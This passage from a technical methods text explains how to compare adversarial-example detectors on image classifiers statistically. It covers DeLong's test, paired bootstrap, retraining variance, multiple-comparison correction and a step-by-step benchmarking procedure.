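The formula also shows which of the indirect leads on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance. An indirect gap combines four AUROCs, so its squared standard error is the sum of theirs if the errors are independent. With 1,000 inputs per class in both environments, the standard error of the gap is about 0.019 for FGSM, 0.008 for JSMA and 0.010 for Carlini-Wagner. The FGSM gap of 0.115 is six times its standard error. The other two gaps, 0.013 and 0.007, are less than twice theirs, so they do not establish which detector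 is better. Even so, LID's raw lead of 0.074 on Carlini-Wagner disappears after adjusting for the environment.

### Paired tests

When two detectors score the same images, they share some errors, and a paired test accounts for this. DeLong's test does so by splitting each AUROC into contributions from individual images. An adversarial image's contribution is the fraction of clean images it outscores, and a clean image's is the fraction of adversarial images that outscore it.

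Suppose detector A gives four clean images the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and four adversarial images the scores 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Detector B gives the same scores except that the second adversarial image gets 0.38 instead of 0.5. These are the contributions:

| | Adversarial images | Clean images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.8125 |
| Detector B | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 |
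| Difference | 0, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0 | 0.0625 |

The variance of the AUROC difference is the variance of the four adversarial differences divided by 4, plus the variance of the four clean differences divided by 4. This is 0.0156/4 + 0.0156/4 = 0.0078, so the standard error is 0.088. It would have been 0.27 if each detector had scored separate images. The test divides the AUROC difference by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. Here the result is 0.0625/0.088 = 0.7, which is not significant at the 5% level because it is within ±1.96. Four images per class are far too few for a real test, but the calculation is the same with 1,000.

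A bootstrap test estimates the standard error of the difference between two AUROCs by resampling. The R package *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) draws new test sets from the original one, 2,000 by default, sampling with replacement and keeping the number of inputs in each class unchanged. It computes both AUROCs on each new test set and uses the standard deviation of their differences as the standard error. Robin and colleagues note that a small difference between strongly correlated curves can be significant, while a larger one in a small sample may not be.

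The bootstrap is slower than DeLong's test, but it can compare partial AUROCs, which cover only part of the curve. In Robin and colleagues' example, two predictors of recovery from a brain haemorrhage had almost the same partial area at false-positive rates up to 10% (3.1% and 3.0%, out of a possible 10%, p = 0.8). At true-positive rates above 90%, their areas were 4.3% and 1.4%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.005). Researchers should therefore decide which part of the curve matters before testing.

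Detector test sets often include the same photograph as a clean original, a noisy copy and one or more adversarial versions. These versions aren't independent, but the usual tests assume they are. A bootstrap that resamples whole photographs, each with all its versions, preserves this dependence.

Repeated runs on the same images do not count as extra images, because their results are not independent. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of ignoring such dependence in cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. It compared pairs of models with equal expected performance, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference 5% of the time. DeLong's test found one 21% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% after 30 rounds.

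Large tables also produce some significant results by chance. The 2021 tables allow 29 comparisons between the BIM-based detector and a rival. If no detector were better than another, tests at the 5% level would still give one or two significant results on average. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses DeLong's test together with a paired bootstrap, and suggests the Holm-Bonferroni correction for sets of comparisons. With 29 tests, the smallest p-value must then be below 0.05/29, or about 0.0017, to count as significant.

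### Variation from retraining the target model

DeLong's test and the bootstrap account only for variation in the test images. The target model, the trained detector and the attack stay the same, so a significant result means the difference would probably hold for new images on the same network. It might not hold if someone trained the same architecture again.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured how much different sources of randomness affect a benchmark score. On five tasks, including CIFAR-10 classification, they varied one source at a time over 200 training runs. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training data or repeating the search for good parameter settings. The total variation was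 about as large as typical published improvements.

They measured the performance of the trained models, not of detectors that protect them. Retraining could affect detectors more, because two networks with the same accuracy may have different activations and decision boundaries.

More test images cannot replace retraining. Suppose the AUROC difference between two detectors varies between trained networks with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a paired test on one network has a standard error of 0.004. The total standard error for one network is √(0.02² + 0.004²) = 0.0204. Using ten times as many test images would reduce it only to 0.0200, while using five trained networks with the original test images would reduce it to about 0.010.

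Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible between runs, because this gives a better estimate of average performance for the same computing time. That is the right way to rank detectors, but to find out why results differ, it is better to hold everything constant except the factor under study.

### A step-by-step procedure

1. Reproduce each rival's published score in its original environment. Use the original code, target model and adversarial images if they are available, and compare the gap between the two scores with its standard error. For mutation testing on FGSM, the published 0.8956 and the re-run 0.8617 are about three standard errors apart, assuming 1,000 inputs per class. A gap that large needs an explanation before anyone uses either score in a ranking.

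2. Port the code and match its outputs on fixed inputs. Save a few hundred clean and adversarial images with exact pixel values and run them through both versions. Compare the target model's logits first, then the attack's gradients and finally the detector's score for each image, so that the first mismatch points to the faulty part. Any random choices, such as minibatches or mutants, must be the same in both versions.

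3. Change one factor at a time. Suppose two environments differ in framework, target model, attack code and attack settings. Testing every combination takes 16 runs. Starting from one environment and changing each factor separately takes five, but this misses interactions. A compromise is to do the same from both ends, which takes ten runs and gives two estimates for each factor. If changing the attack code lowers the AUROC by 0.08 from one end and 0.01 from the other, its effect depends on the other factors. After a change of target model, run the attack again.

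4. Give all methods equal tuning. Allow each detector the same number of trial settings, the same tuning images and the same tuning attacks, and keep the test images out of the process. Choices of layers and classifiers count as tuning too.

5. Report more than the AUROC. Give separate results for seen and unseen attacks, and state each attack's success rate and settings. Add the share of attacks that the detector catches at a low false-positive rate such as 1%, with a threshold chosen on separate clean images. This needs a large clean set. With 100 clean images, a 1% threshold depends on a single image, and with 1,000 the measured false-positive rate still has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. With 10,000 images it is 0.1.

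### When time or computing power is short

Researchers who cannot reliably port the rival detectors can skip the second step and use an own-environment comparison. If they can manage one port, they should run the strongest rival in one other environment to get at least one check on whether the ranking holds there.

A paper that only ranks detectors under stated conditions can skip the third step, but it should then not claim to explain why a detector's score changed. Equal tuning can also take little work if every method, including the new one, runs with settings fixed in advance.

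Retraining a CIFAR-10 network three to five times is usually feasible, though retraining an ImageNet classifier several times may take too much compute. Dropping MNIST and cutting near-duplicate attacks would free some time for retraining. Ten versions of PGD add less information than one single-step attack, one that minimises the perturbation and one with high confidence.

The first step should stay, at least for one attack per rival, because without it a low score could mean the code is not working properly. The reporting in the fifth step should stay too. Success rates and detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate come from predictions and scores the researcher already has, so they require almost no extra computing.
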